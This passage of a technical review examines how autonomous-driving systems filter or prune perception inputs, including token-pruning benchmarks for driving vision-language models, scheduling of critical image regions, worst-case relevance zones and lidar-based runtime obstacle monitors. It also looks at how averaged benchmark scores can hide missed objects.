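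The planner had also learned a filter that nobody designed. At roadworks, it reacted to the traffic cones but ignored the large warning sign in front of them. When the researchers removed the cones, it drove towards the sign as if the lane were clear. All the roadworks in its training data had cones, so it could learn to respond to roadworks without using the sign.

Closed-loop results also depend on how the other traffic behaves. *AETHER* (2026) ran four driving systems through the same scenes, both with recorded traffic and with traffic that reacted. Collisions that were not the car's fault fell for all four systems when the traffic could react. With recorded traffic, 98 per cent of those collisions were rear-end crashes. The car had rarely braked hard beforehand, but the recorded vehicles behind it kept to their original speeds. Log replay could therefore make a filter look less safe than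 it is by including crashes that a real driver would have avoided. Reactive traffic can make a filter look safer than it is, because a cyclist the filter missed may swerve and prevent a collision.

Good predictions on recorded drives are also weak evidence of safe behaviour in a closed loop. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026), a model trained only on recordings collided in 1.4 per cent of six-second runs at a busy intersection when it planned once and followed that plan. When it planned again every half second, as a real car must, it collided in 14 per cent. For a model trained in a closed loop, the same change raised the collision rate from 1.3 to 5.8 per cent. Tolstaya and colleagues and Roelofs and colleagues measured only predictions on recordings, so their results do not show how much a filter would change the number of collisions.

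A useful closed-loop test would also have to be large. If a car with a filter gets through 500 independent scenes without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A researcher would need about 3,750 pedestrian encounters without a miss to show that a filter's miss rate is below 0.08 per cent, the stricter break-even rate in the theory section's braking example.

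## Benchmark experiments: pruning sensor data and image tokens

The planners in the previous section chose among agents that the system had already detected. Filters can also act earlier, removing image patches or regions of a camera frame before the system has identified any objects. A mistake at this stage is harder to correct, because if a filter removes the patches showing a pedestrian, the system may never detect that pedestrian or be able to rank them. Researchers test these filters mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of recorded images with questions or labels attached.

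### Where the tokens come from and what they cost

Most of the pruning experiments use DriveMM, a driving model that answers written questions about camera images. It divides each image into a grid of 27 by 27 patches, or 729 tokens, so six cameras produce the 4,374 tokens mentioned in the first section. For video, a coarser setting uses 196 tokens per image, but five successive frames from each of six cameras make thirty images, or 5,880 tokens.

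The model first reads all the tokens at once and compares them in pairs, which is why long inputs are so slow. This phase is called prefill. It then writes the answer piece by piece, which is called decoding. Pruning mainly speeds up prefill. When Xiong and colleagues' method, Prune2Drive, kept 438 of the 4,374 tokens, prefill ran 6.40 times faster but decoding only 1.09 times faster. The memory needed to store the tokens fell from 2,293 to 230 megabytes.

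The whole answer therefore speeds up much less. Yang and colleagues report that the full model takes 5.58 seconds to answer, including 1.97 seconds for prefill. They found that Prune2Drive made the whole answer 1.48 times as fast, which would cut the time to about 3.8 seconds. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers about 75 metres in that time, so pruning alone does not make such a model fast enough to react to a sudden hazard.

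### How pruning methods choose what to keep

The simplest methods use the attention weights that the transformer already calculates. FastV, a single-image method that the driving papers use for comparison, deletes the image tokens that receive the least attention from the words of the question. As the previous section explained, attention is an unreliable guide to which agents matter. It also tends to favour tokens late in the sequence, which is a problem when there are several cameras. In one of Xiong and colleagues' examples, FastV kept many near-duplicate tokens from the rear camera and missed two cars in the front view.

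Other methods look for diversity, which means keeping tokens that differ from one another. Prune2Drive applies this procedure to each camera image:

1. Pick one token at random and put it in the kept set.
2. For every other token, calculate the distance to each kept token and note the smallest. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two tokens' lists of numbers, so tokens with similar content are close together.
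3. Add the token whose smallest distance is the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set reaches its limit, which averages 72 of the 729 tokens at the strictest setting.

The selection takes about 0.02 seconds per image. Xiong and colleagues justify the method with a bound on the error in the model's output. For each camera, they measure the distance from every dropped token to the nearest kept one and take the largest. If similar tokens lead to similar outputs, the error is at most a constant times a weighted sum of these distances over the cameras. Like the bounds in the theory section, this one depends on the worst case rather than the average. Nobody knows the constant for a real driving model, so the bound does not show that any particular error is small.

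A method can also give some cameras more tokens than others. Prune2Drive sets each camera's share in advance by trying different shares on 500 sample questions and maximising

R − λ(α₁ + α₂ + … + α₆)

where αᵢ is the share of tokens kept from camera i, λ is the penalty for keeping tokens, and R measures how closely the wording of the model's answers matches the reference answers. The search takes three hours on a data-centre processor, and the shares then stay fixed. A camera that rarely matters in the sample questions gets few tokens, even if it sometimes shows the only hazard.

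MVPruner, the method of Yang and colleagues, recalculates each camera's share of the image tokens for every question. Before the first layer of the language model, it keeps more tokens from cameras with varied content, and at layer 16 it shifts the shares towards cameras that the question concerns. Yang and colleagues chose this order after finding that the model's middle layers were best at identifying a camera named in the question. The shift at layer 16 helps when the question is about an object in the rear view. An instruction such as "plan a safe path" names no camera, so the method has less information for favouring the rear camera when a cyclist approaches from behind.

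With video, a method can also use change over time. Sha, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ST-Prune*, score each token by

‖x − x̄‖² + e^(2t/T)

where x is the token at a given position in frame t of T, and x̄ is the average of the tokens at that position over all the frames. The first term favours patches that change, such as those showing a moving car. The second favours recent frames, because a method that looked only for motion might discard a traffic light or a stop sign. The method scales both terms to the same range before adding them and then looks for tokens that combine a high score with diversity.

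A second step removes duplicates where neighbouring cameras overlap. Each token gets the score

1 − ½(s_left + s_right)

where s_left and s_right are its similarities to the most similar token in the camera view on either side. A low score makes the method less likely to keep the token. This creates a risk that the theory section described for duplicated sensors. If two cameras both see a pedestrian, each view's tokens lose points because the other view has a copy, and the method then selects tokens from each view independently. It could drop both copies. The diversity requirement works against this but does not rule it out.

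### Speed and scores at 25 and 10 per cent of tokens

The table gives the main benchmark scores, where higher is better. DriveLM and DriveLMM-o1 contain questions about scenes from six cameras. LingoQA uses video from one camera, while NuInstruct and OmniDrive use video from six. MAPLM tests understanding of lanes and road layout. A model also named DriveLMM-o1 answers the questions in the DriveLMM-o1 benchmark, and DriveMM answers those in the other benchmarks.

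| Method | Benchmark | All tokens | 25% kept | 10% kept | Prefill speed-up at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune2Drive | DriveLM | 59.1 | 58.3 | 57.4 | 6.40× |
| Prune2Drive | DriveLMM-o1 | 74.2 | 69.3 | 68.3 | 2.64× |
| ST-Prune | DriveLM | 59.1 | 58.8 | 57.9 | not given |
| ST-Prune | LingoQA | 70.8 | 68.2 | 65.2 | not given |
| ST-Prune | NuInstruct | 28.4 | 29.1 | 27.8 | 2.95× |
| ST-Prune | OmniDrive | 64.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 2.47× |
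| MVPruner | DriveLM | 59.1 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 4.97× |
| MVPruner | DriveLMM-o1 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.9 | 3.80× |
| MVPruner | MAPLM | 72.2 | 70.3 | 68.3 | 3.95× |

Sha and colleagues measured speed-ups for the whole answer of 2.84 times on NuInstruct and 1.98 times on OmniDrive. MVPruner's overall speed-ups range from 1.38 to 2.69 times. On DriveLM, its selection step takes 164 milliseconds, about 3 per cent of the time the unpruned model needs.

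Deleting nine tokens in ten therefore lowers the score by between 0 and 8 per cent. Small differences between the methods mean little, since Prune2Drive scored 70.3 on DriveLMM-o1 when Yang and colleagues ran it, two points more than Xiong and colleagues had reported. A few scores rose after pruning, which Sha and colleagues attribute to removing redundant tokens that distract the language model. That is plausible for repeated views of the same road surface, but they did not test the explanation separately.

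### Buses, white vehicles and an unreported risk

Xiong and colleagues show two scenes, one with an orange bus and one with three white vehicles, in which Prune2Drive kept very few tokens from these safety-relevant objects. The patches on the side of a bus look almost the same, so once the method has kept one, the others rank last because they are close to a kept token. A small sign with an unusual pattern may therefore keep all its tokens while a bus that fills much of the image keeps only a few. The method treats similar patches as redundant, but the number of orange patches also indicates how large the bus is and where it ends. Xiong and colleagues do not report whether the model's answers about these scenes were wrong.

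In one example, Sha and colleagues asked the model about risks to the car as another vehicle approached. The model had thirty images, from six cameras at five moments, and the vehicle appeared only in the latest one from the rear right camera. With two of the rival pruning methods, VisPruner and DivPrune, the model answered that there was no risk. With a third, PACT, it reported an object in the wrong camera and drew a box around the entire image. With ST-Prune, it named the correct camera, and its box overlapped the true one by about 90 per cent.

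Sha and colleagues describe the vehicle as small, but the coordinates they give for it cover 23 per cent of the camera image. DivPrune had also kept some tokens close to the vehicle. Sha and colleagues suggest that scattered background tokens diluted the useful ones, so the model could not interpret the scene. If they are right, a test for such failures would have to check the model's answer or decision, not just count the tokens that survive on each object. The example comes from the developers of the method that succeeded, and one scene cannot show how often any of the four methods fails.

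Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness in Prune2Drive's use of a fixed share of tokens for each camera. Most of the sample questions used to set the shares were about the front and rear views, so those cameras received the most tokens. When a question was about objects at the front left, Prune2Drive had not kept the relevant information.

### How a good average can hide a missing object

The clearest evidence comes from the NuInstruct results for DivPrune. On the benchmark's test of locating objects in the image, the model scored 22.3 out of 100 without pruning and zero with DivPrune, whether 25 or 10 per cent of the tokens were kept. Meanwhile, the score for how closely its descriptions matched the reference wording rose from 24.7 to about 34. The overall score combines these results with two others, and at 10 per cent of tokens it was still 81 per cent of the original. With DivPrune,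 the model also kept 96.5 per cent of its original score on OmniDrive, but that benchmark scores only the wording, so its results alone would not have revealed that the model could no longer locate objects.

ST-Prune shows a milder version of the same effect. When it kept 10 per cent of the tokens, its overall NuInstruct score fell by 2 per cent, but its location score fell by 12 per cent, from 22.3 to 19.7.

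Gains on one kind of question can also offset losses on another. Yang and colleagues tested Prune2Drive on STSnu, a set of multiple-choice questions about driving videos. With 10 per cent of the tokens kept, the average score fell only from 44.2 to 43.2. But the score for questions about the car's own manoeuvre dropped from 43.2 to 31.9, while the score for questions about its behaviour towards another agent rose from 59.3 to 72.8. Changes this large suggest that pruning considerably altered the model's answers.

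MAPLM reports the share of questions answered correctly and, as a stricter measure, the share of scenes in which every answer is correct. When FastV kept 10 per cent of tokens, the share of correct answers fell from 85.9 to 76.2 per cent, and the share of fully correct scenes fell further, from 58.6 to 33.1 per cent. The stricter measure is more relevant to driving safety because one wrong judgement about a scene can cause a crash.

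Some of the scores also come from language models that grade the answers. On DriveLM, this grade makes up 40 per cent of the total score. FastV cut the model's accuracy on that benchmark from 81 to 68 per cent, but the grade fell only from 65.4 to 63.5. On DriveLMM-o1, the grader rates each answer from 1 to 10 on twelve criteria, including whether it recognises the main risks. An answer that overlooked the main hazard and got 2 for risk would still average 7.5 if it got 8 on the other eleven criteria.

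Scores for planned paths have the same problem. Suppose a planner's path ends 0.50 metres from the recorded one on average over 1,000 scenes. After pruning, the planner fails to detect a pedestrian in two scenes, and its path continues 10 metres past where the human driver stopped. The average error rises to only 0.52 metres, and a two-centimetre improvement in each of the other scenes would cancel the increase.

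A per-object miss rate would expose these losses. For every labelled object that the model finds with all its tokens, a tester would check whether it still finds the object after pruning, and calculate

miss rate = objects lost through pruning / objects found without pruning

If DriveLM accuracy falls from 81 to 78 per cent, the model may have become slightly worse at everything, or, if three in a hundred questions are about cyclists, it may now be getting all of those wrong. Separate miss rates for cyclists, pedestrians and vehicles, at different distances and in each camera, would distinguish the two. Testers would also need to record how long each miss lasts, because the system in the theory section's braking example could tolerate far more temporary misses than permanent ones. None of the three pruning papers reports these figures.

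### Processing critical regions first

A scheduler at this stage can also process the most urgent parts of an image first. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *On Removing Algorithmic Priority Inversion from Mission-critical Machine Inference Pipelines*, point out that a neural network normally processes a whole frame at one priority, so it processes a nearby vehicle spinning out of control no sooner than distant scenery. They call this algorithmic priority inversion, after a problem in operating systems where urgent work waits behind less urgent work.

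In this design, lidar first locates the objects, which takes less than five milliseconds, and software cuts the matching rectangles out of the camera image. Each rectangle gets a priority and a deadline based on the time until the car would reach the object. If an object appears in several frames, the system keeps only the newest rectangle. A four-stage network then identifies the objects. It can give a rough answer after the first stage and a better one after each further stage, so the scheduler can interrupt work on a distant car when a closer one appears. The graphics processor can process rectangles together if they are the same size and at the same stage, and the scheduler repeatedly picks the group with the greatest expected benefit.

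Liu and colleagues tested this scheduler on an embedded NVIDIA computer, using only front-camera images from recorded Waymo drives. Compared with existing schedulers on the same hardware, it improved the average quality of the results and nearly eliminated missed deadlines. They also prove that, with four stages, a slower version that finds the best schedule between each pair of frames achieves at least a sixth of the total benefit possible with perfect knowledge of future frames. This guarantee covers the sum over all objects, so it does not ensure that the system processes any particular pedestrian in time.

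The design also contains two hard filters. It discards everything outside the rectangles, so the network never processes an object that the lidar missed. It also deletes any rectangle still waiting when its deadline passes, so under heavy load, prioritising some rectangles can mean removing others. Liu and colleagues accept occasional errors because they assume that a separate, simpler subsystem prevents collisions.

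Hardware can impose the same kind of wait. Guan, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *MESC*, measured how long an urgent task has to wait on a neural-network chip that cannot interrupt its current job. The wait ranged from tens of thousands of clock cycles to several hundred million. On a chip running at a billion cycles per second, 300 million cycles take 0.3 seconds. They modified an open-source chip to switch tasks after any instruction, which ended these waits at least 250 times faster and added less than 5 per cent overhead. This speeds up the handling of urgent inputs without filtering out any data, although someone still has to decide which tasks are urgent.

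Sakib, Hu and Abdelzaher (2025), in *CSRAP*, developed a scheduler that needs only a camera. It runs an object detector on one full frame in ten. In the frames between, a fast motion estimate predicts where the detected objects have moved. The software cuts out those regions, shrinks some of them, packs them together into a small image called a canvas and runs the detector on that. To decide which objects to check and at what resolution, it calculates an uncertainty for each:

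U = w(t − t₀)/A

Here t − t₀ is the time since the last check, A is the expected accuracy at the chosen resolution, and w combines the object's importance with how fast its position becomes uncertain. The scheduler tries to minimize the largest U, so one neglected object counts even if the average U is low.

On a small embedded computer, the method took 78.3 milliseconds per frame, compared with 419 for detection on the full frame. Sakib and colleagues also report recall, the share of real objects that the detector found, for all objects, for critical ones and for those within 30 metres. Their method had the highest recall of the six schedulers they compared. Even when the detector processed every full frame with no time limit, it missed 13 per cent of critical objects in normal traffic and 18 per cent in busy traffic. The filtered system's recall for critical objects should therefore be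 compared with 87 and 82 per cent, rather than 100.

The design could miss a danger in two ways. The software estimates an object's distance from the width of its box, assuming that all objects of a class are about the same size, so a child may seem farther away than an adult at the same distance. The canvas also contains only objects that the system is already tracking. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van just after a full inspection, the detector may not check that area again for a second, and processing the next full frame takes another 0.4 seconds. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 20 metres in those 1.4 seconds.

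The average results barely reflect this wait. When Sakib and colleagues varied the interval between full inspections from 5 to 25 frames (0.5 to 2.5 seconds), detection performance stayed fairly stable. Most objects remain in view for many frames, so the few that have just appeared have little effect on the average. A miss rate for objects in their first second of visibility would show how much the longer interval matters.

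### Choosing visual features for fast drones

A drone that flies without satellite positioning can estimate its own movement by combining an inertial sensor with a camera that tracks distinctive points, called features, from frame to frame. Tracking every feature takes too long, so the drone has to filter out most of them. *Attention and Anticipation in Fast Visual-Inertial Navigation* (Carlone and Karaman, 2016) presents a method that chooses the features that should improve the estimate most over the next few seconds. The software predicts the drone's motion from its current commands and gives less weight to features that will soon leave the camera's view. Before a sharp turn, for example, it favours features that will still be visible afterwards.

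They represent what the drone knows about its motion by an information matrix, in which larger values mean less uncertainty:

Ω(S) = Ω₀ + Σ pₗΔₗ, summed over the chosen features l in S

Ω₀ is the information available without the camera, Δₗ is the information feature l would add, and pₗ is the probability that the drone can keep tracking that feature. One way to score a set of features is the logarithm of the matrix's determinant, which reflects overall uncertainty. Another is the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, which reflects uncertainty in the worst direction.

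Checking every possible set would take too long, so a greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the feature that raises the score most until it reaches the limit. Carlone and Karaman prove a bound on how far the result can fall short of the best set of that size. The proof uses submodularity, the property that a feature adds less when the set already contains more. For scores with this property, including the determinant score, a classical theorem guarantees that the greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the greatest possible improvement.

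The smallest eigenvalue does not always have this property, because of coupling. Suppose the drone starts with one unit of information about its sideways position and one about its forward position. Feature A adds four units sideways, and feature C adds one unit forward. Either feature alone leaves the smaller value at one, but together they raise it to two. A greedy algorithm that evaluates one feature at a time cannot detect this gain, and its guarantees for this score are weaker.

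Even the stronger guarantee only compares the chosen features with the best set of the same size, which may still be inadequate if the limit is too low or the scene has little texture. The guarantee also depends on a simplified model that assumes accurate rotation measurements and a correct prediction of the drone's path. Most importantly for safety, it covers only the drone's estimate of its own movement. A power line across the flight path may provide no useful features for that estimate, and the algorithm could discard every point on it without lowering the score, so the drone needs a separate way to detect obstacles.

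In Carlone and Karaman's experiments, the method estimated position more accurately than methods that chose features by appearance, which lost track of the drone's motion altogether in aggressive manoeuvres. *Non-submodular Visual Attention for Robot Navigation* (2025) tested four newer selection algorithms, partly on a small robot car. Using fewer features saves time, but in these tests it consistently made the estimates less accurate.

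### Open-loop tests and the absence of collision counts

The tests of Prune2Drive, ST-Prune and MVPruner were open-loop, meaning the model's output did not affect its next input. The models answered questions about recorded images and never drove a car, even in a simulator. Xiong and colleagues call the lack of closed-loop evaluation a key limitation, and Sha and colleagues leave such evaluation to future work. The studies by Liu and colleagues and by Sakib and colleagues also used recorded drives. Carlone and Karaman measured position errors in simulation and on recorded flights. The robot-car study came closer to closed-loop conditions by taking the car's control into account, but it too reports estimation accuracy and computing time, and none of these studies measured collisions.

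Open-loop benchmarks can miss the benefits of filtering as well as the harm. In the question-answering tests, the recorded scene does not change while the model computes, so an answer that takes 5.6 seconds scores the same as one that takes 3.8. The scheduling tests account for time, because a late result counts as a missed deadline or describes an outdated frame. The closed-loop comparison in the previous section would show whether faster answers prevent more collisions than pruning tokens causes, if each model's real computing time delayed the car's response.

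## Worst-case analysis and runtime monitors

The tests described so far measure how often a filter fails, but a rare, dangerous miss may never occur in them. Worst-case analysis calculates which objects could endanger the car, so that the filter drops only the others. A runtime monitor is a simpler detector that runs beside the main system and can apply the brakes if the main system misses an object. Both methods offer guarantees that depend on assumptions about sensors, speeds and other drivers.

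### Objects that cannot limit the car's safe actions

Mori, Storms and Peters, in *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories*, call an object irrelevant only if it cannot limit the ego vehicle's safe actions, even in the worst case that the uncertainties allow. Honda's risk threshold is less strict, since it drops agents whose risk is low but not zero. Mori and colleagues wanted to establish which objects a perception system must detect in offline tests of highway driving, but an on-board filter could use the same formulas. Their method has five steps:

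1. State what the car can do, including its latency and the braking it can guarantee.
2. Derive from German traffic law what the car must do. For example, it must be able to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if that vehicle brakes suddenly, and it must not impede others unnecessarily.
3. Sort each pair of vehicles into cases, such as following, being followed, approaching head-on and merging. Several cases can apply at once, because the method does not assume that the road layout is known.
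4. Assume the worst motion in each case. During the latency, the ego vehicle accelerates towards the object as hard as tyre grip allows, because the planner has not yet had a chance to respond. The other vehicle does whatever is most dangerous throughout.
5. Treat the object as relevant if the car could then break one of its duties in any of the cases.

When the ego vehicle follows another, the vehicle ahead is irrelevant only if the distance d between them satisfies

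d > s₁ + s₂ + v₁t + ½At² + (v₁ + At)²/2b − v₂²/2A

Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the vehicle ahead, s₁ and s₂ allow for their sizes, t is the latency, A is the maximum acceleration tyre grip allows, and b is the ego vehicle's guaranteed braking deceleration. Mori and colleagues set A to 10 m/s², b to 7 m/s² and t to 1.5 seconds, a common figure for the reaction time of surprised human drivers.

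Suppose both vehicles travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and their sizes add up to 5 metres. In the 1.5 seconds before it responds, the ego vehicle accelerates to 45 metres per second and covers 56 metres. It then needs another 145 metres to stop. The vehicle ahead, braking as hard as its tyres allow, stops in 45 metres. The limit is therefore 5 + 56 + 145 − 45 = 161 metres. A filter may drop a vehicle 170 metres ahead, but it must keep one at 150 metres, which a planner with *CoPlanner*'s 100-metre limit would leave out.

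Much of this distance comes from the pessimistic assumption that the ego vehicle accelerates from 108 to 162 km/h during the 1.5-second latency, which no ordinary car can do. If the vehicle kept its speed instead, the limit would be 69 metres. The larger figure is safe but makes the filter keep many vehicles that pose no real threat.

Mori and colleagues applied the method to vehicles that a drone had filmed on German highways. Some were relevant at about 250 metres in the car-following case and at up to 400 metres in other cases. They conclude that circular zones of relevance, which several datasets use, do not suit highways. Vehicles behind the car can matter too, because the car might force them to brake by slowing down or merging in front of them.

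### Why a slower system must consider more

The relevant distance grows quickly with latency, which appears three times in the formula. The table gives this distance when both vehicles travel at the same speed, with the other values unchanged.

| Speed | Latency 0.5 s | Latency 1.0 s | Latency 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 41 m | 74 m | 114 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 64 m | 109 m | 161 m |
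| 40 m/s (144 km/h) | 91 m | 149 m | 212 m |

*Reachability-based Trajectory Design via Exact Formulation of Implicit Neural Signed Distance Functions* (2024) gives a simpler rule for how far a car's sensors must reach:

δ > (T + t_plan)(v_ego + v_obs) + ½√(l² + w²)

where T is the duration of the planned movement, t_plan is the planning time, v_ego and v_obs are the top speeds of the car and of any obstacle, and l and w are the car's length and width. If both top speeds are 30 metres per second, every extra 0.1 seconds of planning adds 6 metres to the required range.

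The extra range can also lengthen the latency. Suppose traffic at 30 metres per second has one vehicle for every 5 metres of road ahead, counting all lanes, and the system's latency is 0.5 seconds plus a fixed processing time for each relevant vehicle. If that time is 10 milliseconds, Mori and colleagues' formula gives a stable result of about 15 vehicles, with a latency of 0.65 seconds and a zone of 77 metres. At 30 milliseconds, the result is 30 vehicles, 1.4 seconds and 150 metres. At 40 milliseconds there is no stable result, because processing the vehicles in the zone always takes long enough to expand the zone and bring in more vehicles.

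A hard filter cannot solve this problem safely, since every vehicle in the zone is relevant under the criterion, and this is a reason to prioritise vehicles instead. The designer has to slow the car, speed up the computation or use less computation on some of the vehicles.

### Safety zones that allow for steering

In *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation* (2022), Topan, Leung and colleagues at NVIDIA also account for how vehicles steer. They call a zone complete if it contains every obstacle that could be critical to safety, and sound if it contains no others. A filter that keeps everything in a complete zone misses no relevant inputs, and if the zone is unsound, the only harm is that the filter also keeps some irrelevant ones. Topan and colleagues therefore require completeness and accept some loss of soundness.

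Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates the zone by starting from all the situations in which two vehicles overlap and working backwards in time to find every situation that could lead there. The result is a function V(z, t), the smallest separation the vehicles could reach within t seconds from a starting situation z, which consists of their relative position, relative heading and two speeds. If V is negative, the vehicles could collide and the obstacle is inside the zone.

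Engineers who use reachability to control a car usually assume that the car tries to avoid a collision. Topan and colleagues instead assume that both vehicles may steer towards each other. This assumption suits a relevance filter, because a car that has not detected an obstacle cannot deliberately avoid it and may turn into its path by chance.

A computer needs 228 seconds to solve the equation for a grid of 7.2 million situations, but only once. Checking an object then takes 4.5 milliseconds, more than the 3 milliseconds per agent available in the theory section's filtering example. Checking fifty agents one after another would take 225 milliseconds. The method is therefore easier to use for testing, its intended purpose, than for filtering on the road. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a similar problem for robots in unknown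 surroundings, where the central challenge is updating such safety information as fast as the robot's data on nearby obstacles changes.

Topan and colleagues compared the false detections inside their reachability zone with those inside a circle whose radius was the ego vehicle's stopping distance plus an allowance for its size. They counted a false detection as critical if the car might have to brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for a vehicle that was not there. An existing detector made 4,644 false detections on the nuScenes driving dataset. The reachability zone contained 35 of them and the circle contained 305. But 13 of the 35 were outside the circle, because its radius does not depend on the other vehicle's speed or direction. Used as a filter, such a circle could drop vehicles that could reach the car while keeping many that could not. Topan and colleagues left missed objects, pedestrians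 and cyclists to future work.

A designer can shrink the zone based on the car's planned manoeuvre. In *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition*, Topan, Chen and colleagues (2023) include only situations in which the car could collide with the other vehicle and still have time to finish that manoeuvre. This made the zones up to 76 per cent smaller for lane changes and right-angle turns. The smaller zone is complete only while the car keeps to the manoeuvre. If the car abandons a lane change to avoid something, the filter has to return to the larger zone when it has the least time to process more objects.

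Other methods get smaller zones by assuming more about how vehicles behave. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2020) bases its zones on responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of formal rules for keeping safe distances. According to the 2022 paper by Topan and colleagues, this method counts a vehicle as critical if it and the automated car would collide while both brake to a stop. Topan and colleagues object that two vehicles may miss each other when both brake in straight lines but collide if one swerves. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) defines its zones by assuming that the automated car stays in its lane, which would exclude some pedestrians the car could hit after swerving.

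### What the guarantees take for granted

All these calculations need accurate positions and speeds. Suppose that in the 30-metre-per-second example the vehicle ahead is travelling at 20 metres per second, but the tracking software reports 30. The filter then uses a limit of 161 metres instead of the correct 186, so it wrongly drops the vehicle at a distance of 170 metres. Topan and colleagues suggest handling uncertainty with a weighted sum over the possible situations. That would turn a worst-case test into an average, in which likelier harmless speeds could outweigh a small chance of a dangerous one. A cautious designer would use the most dangerous speed that the measurements allow.

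Both groups also consider vehicles in pairs, the ego vehicle and one other. This avoids the problem that coupled agents cause for tests that delete one agent at a time, because a worst-case criterion assesses each of two pedestrians as if the other were absent and keeps both. If a pedestrian might cause an oncoming driver to swerve, the zone already covers the swerve because it covers every movement the driver could make. The argument fails if a third vehicle makes the second one move in a way it couldn't on its own, as when a truck hits a parked car and pushes it sideways into the lane.

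The limits on other vehicles are assumptions too. In an example, Topan and colleagues allow the other vehicle to accelerate or brake at no more than 4.5 m/s², less than half of what Mori and colleagues allow. A driver braking in an emergency can exceed 4.5 m/s². For the zone to be complete, the ego vehicle must also respond within 0.5 seconds and then brake at 3.5 m/s² or more, which it might not manage on ice.

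Hidden objects must be handled separately, because a filter cannot assess what the sensors have not detected. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) assumes that an unseen vehicle could emerge from the edge of any blocked view, at any speed within a given range. In simulation, the car slowed down more at a junction when a passing vehicle blocked its view. The car also used its emergency plan when there were no other moving vehicles, so this protection can make it unnecessarily cautious.

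Nobody has a good way to confirm that relevance criteria are right. Mori and colleagues propose running a prediction network on all the objects, then on only those the criterion keeps. They would treat worse predictions as a sign that the criterion dropped something important. Experiments by Roelofs and colleagues suggest that this test would raise many false alarms, because their networks' predictions changed even when the deleted agents had no influence on the driver.

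### Detecting an obstacle without knowing what it is

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Simplex*, designed a runtime monitor to catch objects that a car's main detector misses. The main detector is a neural network, and nobody can verify its behaviour in every possible scene. The monitor instead uses a short geometric procedure that engineers can analyse mathematically. If it finds an obstacle that the main detector missed and that the car could hit before stopping, it brakes the car.

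The monitor can be simple because it does not have to identify the obstacle. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), an earlier paper on the same detector, explains why. If the obstacles occupy the regions O₁, O₂, …, O_M, a path is free of collisions when it stays outside the combined region

O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ O_M

This region is the same whether the system labels an object as a truck, a fallen tree or nothing at all. To avoid a collision, the car needs to know how far away the obstacle is and which stretch of road it blocks. Bansal and colleagues limit how far the monitor may overestimate a distance, because an overestimate can cause a crash, while an underestimate only makes the car brake early.

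The argument is sound for stationary obstacles. For moving ones, the type of object helps predict where it can go, since a pedestrian can turn on the spot and a truck cannot. Without that information, a monitor must allow for the possible movements of every type, which leads to more unnecessary braking. The formal guarantee in *Perception Simplex* covers stationary obstacles and those moving away from the car.

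The detector examines the lidar points in each vertical column from the bottom up and calculates the slope between neighbouring points. On a flat road the slope is close to zero, and on the back of a car it is close to 90 degrees. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the detector marks an obstacle. When two lidar beams hit an upright obstacle, the slope changes from zero on the road to some angle α between the last road point and the first obstacle point, and then to 90 degrees between the two obstacle points. The two changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 degrees or more, well over the threshold. The detector therefore always registers an obstacle tall enough for two beams to hit it, as long as the road is flat and the measurements are exact. Bansal and colleagues extend the analysis to sloping roads, raised obstacles and measurement noise.

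Because the beams spread apart, the minimum height for certain detection increases with distance. This sets a maximum safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the car's braking, L is the latency and D is the distance at which detection is certain, less a safety margin. For a simulated lidar, an obstacle 0.75 metres high and braking of 7.5 m/s², the limit was 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h. Working backwards, D is only about 21 metres, although the lidar has a range of 100 metres. The detector often finds obstacles farther away, but the proof does not cover them.

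### How the monitor performed

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from a Waymo dataset. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled objects, counted frame by frame. The researchers excluded 5,194 that were too close for the main lidar and kept only the 7,565 that the car might hit before it could stop. An automatic check counted 7,402 of these as detected. After inspecting the other 163 by eye, the researchers attributed 153 to inaccurate labels. The remaining ten were views of one vehicle that the detector had found but split in two, so the researchers counted no misses.

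If the 7,565 objects were independent, with no misses, the true miss rate would probably be below 0.04 per cent. But the same vehicle appears in many successive frames, so there are far fewer independent cases. The result also depends on the researchers' own judgement of the 163 doubtful cases, 2.2 per cent of the total.

They then ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at speeds from 5 to 40 metres per second and starting distances from 10 to 100 metres. In a third of the runs, they made the main system miss the vehicle and left the monitor to respond. In another third, the car braked from the start, which is the best any monitor could do. Below 17.71 metres per second, the two sets of runs had identical outcomes, as the theory predicts. At higher speeds, the monitored car collided more often than the car that braked from the start. This is stronger evidence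 than the pruning benchmarks because the simulated car had to act on the detections and the researchers counted collisions. However, the simulations covered only one type of obstacle.

The speed limit assumes a latency of 0.01 seconds. The measured worst cases for the monitor's two stages add up to 0.048 seconds, which would lower the limit slightly, to 17.4 metres per second. If the lidar, computer and brakes together took half a second to respond, the limit would fall to 14.4 metres per second, or 52 km/h.

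### The monitor's own filters and false alarms

A monitor is also a relevance filter. The one in *Perception Simplex* discards every lidar point it classifies as road and every obstacle it classifies as unable to hit the car. The paper's proof covers the step that separates road from obstacles, but not the later steps that group points together and remove noise, so the monitor can lose a real obstacle after the proven step has found it.

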